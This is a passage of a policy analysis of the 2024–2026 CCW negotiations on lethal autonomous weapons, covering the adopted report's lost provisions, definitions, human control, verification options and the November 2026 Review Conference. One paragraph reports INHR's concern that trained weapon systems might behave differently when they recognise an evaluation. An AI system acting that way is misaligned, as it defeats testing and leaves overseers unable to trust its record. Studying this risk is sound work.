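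Two years later the parties settled for a more modest task. According to the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025), the expert group was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature. An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding declaration, so states could accept the mandate whether or not they wanted a treaty.

From 2024 to 2026 the group met for 30 days under a Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who kept revising a draft called the rolling text. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*). By August 2026 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties. The UN General Assembly had also asked the parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations".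 The UN Secretary-General wanted a treaty by 2026, but by March the talks were clearly going to miss that deadline (Le Poidevin 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*).

### What the adopted report kept and lost

The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2026) lists two earlier drafts, from 7 July and 3 September. In August the ICRC listed, by paragraph number, the parts of the July draft it wanted to keep. A week after the adoption, delegations described what remained in the final text. Their statements are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-generated transcript of the preparatory meeting, so quotations from it are approximate.

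| Element | July draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Components must be "functionally integrated" | Components need only be "operating together" |
| Prohibitions | Included a ban on use where nobody can anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | Affirms existing law; no separate ban on unpredictable weapons |
| Human judgement and control | Required, with detailed measures, including human approval of major changes to the mission | Required, with fewer measures; the approval of changes is gone |
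| Testing and review | Realistic and varied tests; a new legal review after a modification | Legal reviews under each state's own obligations; no agreed duty to repeat them |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Required | Gone; people must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects |
| Responsibility | Cannot pass to a machine | Cannot pass to a machine |

Brazil, Norway, Ireland, Cuba and the ICRC described largely the same losses. All of them had wanted a stronger text, but delegations that were more satisfied with it confirmed some of these losses. France said that the technical features of tests and the review of modified systems still needed work, and the United States agreed that the group had run out of time on modifications.

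Delegations disagree about the prohibitions. France found them "clear", while Brazil said the final version had diluted them. Some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, in den Bosch explained, and he removed a whole paragraph on 3 September because he thought "should" would weaken duties that already exist (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, transcript for that day).

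Some of the softening had started earlier. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) reports concern in January that the draft presented legal reviews and testing as recommendations. On 2 September, Mexico was still asking for tests under conditions as unpredictable as real combat (United Nations, *6th Meeting*, 2026).

The lack of a duty to review modified weapons probably matters most for software. Like Article 36, the report leaves open whether a force must review a munition again after retraining its policy or lowering a confidence threshold. Losing the traceability requirement would hurt investigators, who could have cited it when asking for a record of why a weapon fired. The remaining requirement, that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects, is easier to satisfy, because a state could claim to meet it with a good manual that it never shows to outsiders.

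### Which sensors belong to the weapon

The new wording of the definition also makes it harder to know what a review should cover. Writing in EJIL: Talk!, Sari gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under the older phrase, "functionally integrated", the station was not part of the weapon. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser, and because the definition also depends on what a system is "capable of", a sensor might count merely because it could contribute to finding a target. In den Bosch told the group that the new phrase means the same as the old one. Sari doubts this and warns that the new wording might require Article 36 reviews of equipment that is not a weapon.

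Suppose a force links four drones that can spot targets, three computers that can validate those targets and five launchers. These can form 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 chains from drone to launcher, and the chain in use may change from minute to minute. If the force replaces one computer, that alters 20 of the 60 chains.

Reviewing only the launchers would miss the classifier that supplies their targets. Reviewers could examine all 60 chains, but this would be slow, and they would have to repeat part of it with every new component. Inspectors from another state would find verification harder still, because nothing on a launcher shows which computer will later send it targets.

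On the first day of the final session, states disagreed on which components the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel wanted to count only a weapon's "integral" components, because weapons use a lot of outside information. The United States preferred to count components "whose integrated functions" let the system engage a target. Russia opposes new restrictions but wanted the definition to cover systems whose parts sit in separate units.

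### Control and human judgement

Governments disagreed about the human role as much as they did about the definition. In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). By September it had accepted "control and human judgment" and was praising the paragraphs that explain that wording.

Governments also disagreed about the order of the words "judgement" and "control". The African Group wanted judgement to come first and guide control. The United Kingdom preferred to put control first, arguing that states control their systems and only people exercise judgement.

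Italy's delegate said the report allows control to be direct or indirect. Just before the report's adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it does not read the text as requiring constant direct control. Indirect control could plausibly include a time limit, a boundary on a map or a set of rules that staff load into a governor before launch. An officer who approved those settings might then claim to have controlled every attack that followed.

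The scheme that Gubrud and Altmann designed uses sealed records to check that a person ordered each attack. If a state may exercise control in advance, the record would only need to show that a person had approved the mission's limits, which would not prove that anybody had seen the target.

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep the rule that only a human may change the target and mission parameters. A secure log of a governor's settings would make compliance fairly easy to check. Compliance is harder to check for a trained policy that keeps learning in the field, because what it treats as a target can shift without anyone editing a setting.

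### What each position would require someone to check

The second column of this table gives what each party said in August and September 2026. The third column is an inference, since none of them specified how verification would work.

| Party | What it said | What would follow for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own form of human control | Each state checks itself, against its own standard |
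| United States | The group should clarify existing law, and states should share their practice voluntarily | National testers and lawyers check; other states learn what the owner tells them |
| United Kingdom | People are accountable, and a system exercises no judgement | National authorities check who set the limits and whether relying on the weapon was reasonable |
| China | The definition should cover weapons designed to kill people | Somebody must establish what the designers intended |
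| India | The definition should mention lethal force, and rules must not hamper peaceful technology | National authorities check finished weapons but leave shared components alone |
| Israel | Only integral components should count | Reviewers examine the weapon but not the outside sources that feed it |
| Brazil's group of 47 states | States should negotiate an instrument that bans some systems, regulates the others and secures human judgement and control | Somebody checks the limits and human decisions on each mission |
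| ICRC | A treaty should ban autonomous weapons that target people, and unpredictable ones | Somebody checks target profiles and test results |

### Leaving the checks to each state

Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and Arkin makes a similar case for robots with governors. But if each state also chooses its own form of human control, a state with a carefully tested governor and a state with only a kill box could both report that humans were in control, and there would be no common standard for disputing either claim.

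The American proposal offers more, suggesting specialist subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges that would serve as a "confidence building and transparency measure". India also wanted states to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. Such exchanges could be useful if states disclosed, for example, how many trials they run and what leads them to retest a weapon. Other governments would still have to trust the answers, and the Pentagon has so far said little about how it applies its own directive.

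Britain's delegate said, "It is not the system that exercises judgment, it is the human." He did not say so, but if he is right, a governor's approval of a strike can't replace an officer's judgement, and investigators would have to find out who chose the governor's rules and thresholds and what that person knew about its errors. The records of this belong to the armed forces, so national authorities would examine them unless a treaty gave someone else access.

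### Definitions that few weapons meet

A state can also limit its obligations by narrowing the definition of an autonomous weapon. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that in 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal". In August 2026 Russia proposed adding "causing death to a person", while the United States, India and Israel wanted "with lethal force". Norway objected that a test based on deaths could be applied only after the weapon had fired.

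In the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, the main sentence of the definition did not mention death. The adopted sentence refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", which looks like a concession to these states, but in den Bosch recorded that the words "is capable of" also apply to that phrase. A munition able to destroy a tank with its crew therefore meets the definition even if it has only hit empty tanks.

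China's proposed definition was narrower because it depended on the designers' intent. Norway replied that designers build most weapons to produce a physical effect that people can use for different purposes. It argued that China's definition would cover only anti-personnel weapons and that intent would be hard to prove.

The CCW has faced this problem before with its Protocol III, which covers incendiary weapons "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. A white phosphorus shell designed to make smoke can fall outside that definition, though it may cause the same burns. India's delegate acknowledged that the phrase had caused disputes, but thought "designed to" on its own would be different.

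A definition based on what a weapon can do would be easier to verify than one based on what it was designed to do. An inspector with a copy of a munition could test its capabilities, at least with the software installed that day. To learn what its designers intended, the inspector would need contracts and design files, which the owner could have written with the definition in mind. The group rejected the wording based on design, but its definition allows for later changes, so states can raise the matter again.

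### Checking a ban or a duty of control

The ICRC, Sri Lanka and the Holy See have asked for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants one mainly because it sees a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on wounded or surrendering soldiers. Such a ban is simple to state but would be hard to check in advance for any munition with a camera, because its list of targets is in its software. Investigators would have more evidence after an attack. If a drone had dived on a man walking alone, they could ask its owner to explain. The owner might reply that a person had steered it, and sealed records of human commands could help to test that answer.

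Limits on time and place are easier to check because a weapon can record both. Brazil tried to add time to the definition of autonomous weapons, which excludes a weapon if people have chosen its specific target. Brazil wanted this exclusion to apply only if they had also chosen "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Suppose an officer sends a munition after a particular tank, and two days later it finds the tank parked beside a school the officer knew nothing about. The munition would count as autonomous under Brazil's wording, but apparently not under the adopted wording.

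Brazil's group did not make clear who would do the checking. Without an international body, national authorities would be responsible for it, as they are under the American position, but all states would at least be checking against the same written limits.

### Governors, training and source code

No position in the table relies on a governor or on learned restraint. Russia's claim that autonomous weapons can reduce harm assumes that something restrains them, but its delegate did not specify what. The required measures could apply to either design. The dropped requirements for predictability and traceability would have favoured governors, because their written rules are easier to trace.

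INHR, an organisation that brings together experts from states with military AI, came closest to addressing the problems of trained systems. It urged states to guard against goals that drift during a mission and to test whether systems behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. If a weapon could tell a trial from a battle, thirty thousand trials without a failure would be little evidence of how it would behave in combat.

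Nobody at these sessions proposed letting one state inspect another's weapons. France's delegate listed "verification measures" among the report's contents, but he was probably referring to each state's own tests and reviews. Türkiye made the most explicit statement on access, and opposed it. Its delegate said that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". That objection would apply to any scheme that needs to compare a fielded weapon's software with an approved version, unless it compared only hashes.

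### What the existing protocols require

The convention's five protocols offer models for reporting and consultation, but none for inspection. Amended Protocol II of 1996, on mines and booby-traps, has the most detailed duties. Its parties report annually on matters such as mine clearance, legislation and their steps to meet the technical requirements. They must punish serious violations and consult one another, directly or through the UN Secretary-General, if problems arise. Protocol V of 2003, on explosive remnants of war, requires parties to record the explosive munitions they use, as far as practicable, and to share the records after the fighting so that others can clear the munitions.

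The protocols on undetectable fragments, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers contain no reporting requirements of their own. In 2006 the parties agreed on a compliance mechanism for the whole convention, but it too depends on consultation and on the information states choose to provide.

Amended Protocol II contains a numerical standard for a weapon that acts without an operator. Of the anti-personnel mines that an aircraft or gun scatters, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. By the statistical rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes a test of about 3,000 mines in which none still works after that time. The states that use the mines do the testing themselves. A similar limit for autonomous weapons would be harder to test, because a mine either works or doesn't, while whether an attack is wrongful depends on the scene.

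These duties could be adapted:

| Existing duty | Possible version for autonomous weapons | What would remain unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Report on technical requirements | Report on test conditions, thresholds and retesting | Whether the report is true |
| Maximum failure rate | Maximum rate of wrongful attacks in agreed tests | Whether the tests resemble the war |
| Record of munitions used | Sealed record of the evidence, rules and settings for each attack | Whether the record is complete |
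| Consultation | Questions about a suspicious attack | Whatever the owner declines to answer |

None of this would stop a determined cheat. It would make honest states easier to recognise, because they would have something specific to show.

### Existing law or a new treaty

Opponents of a treaty correctly argue that the law of armed conflict already covers every weapon, including ones nobody had imagined when states wrote it. Russia concludes that further bans are unnecessary. Türkiye fears that new wording could impose duties from treaties it never joined, and India worries about civilian technology. Singapore supports binding rules as a long-term aim but warned that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out.

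Supporters of a treaty reply that general rules leave too much to national interpretation. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches". New Zealand argued that a treaty would set common standards and strengthen compliance with existing law. Stop Killer Robots cited a growing number of reports of autonomous weapons in combat, some involving civilian casualties, as a reason not to wait.

Supporters of a treaty have the better case on verification, provided the treaty sets specific limits, such as a maximum of two hours' flight or a ban on attacking anything except listed vehicles. Outsiders can rarely check compliance with the general rules, because whether an attack was lawful often depends on information that only the attacker holds. They could check specific limits more easily. A treaty that merely repeated the duty of distinction would leave compliance about as hard to check as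 it is now.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account. Løvold openly favours a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates told him because the last talks took place behind closed doors.

Russia held up the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to do it within a year. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark text that delegations have not agreed on. Suggested edits replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate" and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

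On Friday the supporters began making concessions. The proposed "framework protocol" became a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still committed the parties to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and that phrase, and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three both were gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

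Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text, but the objections he reports from the final night are Russia's. In September, the United States called for several years of detailed work and left the form of the result open, which is close to what the conference adopted.

The change of verb need not prevent useful work, since experts can elaborate a reporting form or a testing standard as easily as they can negotiate one. Removing "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more, because the group then has no agreed starting point for the limits that outsiders could most easily check.

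### By 2028, or somewhere else

The parties could still finish a text by 2028 and adopt it as a protocol. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia and the United States could allow its adoption without joining. Either could also block it, since adoption would need consensus.

Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol. With 128 parties, a majority is 65, and Stop Killer Robots counted 66 that were ready to negotiate. But those 66 have not necessarily committed to using this route, and the conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way the convention was adopted, which in practice has meant by consensus.

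The UN General Assembly can start negotiations by majority vote, but the same opponents have been wary of it. The United States and Russia both voted against a resolution to hold three days of talks there on military AI in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation called it the start of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

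States that want a treaty could also negotiate one among themselves, as others did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The mine treaty has stronger compliance rules than anything in the CCW. Its parties must declare how many mines they hold, and they can vote to send a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts to a member they suspect of a violation. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could require sealed records and give inspectors a right to ask for them. However, South Africa, India and South Korea warned against splitting the work between forums. The states that stayed out would also probably include several of those with the most advanced autonomous weapons, so inspectors would have the best access to the armies that least worry their neighbours.
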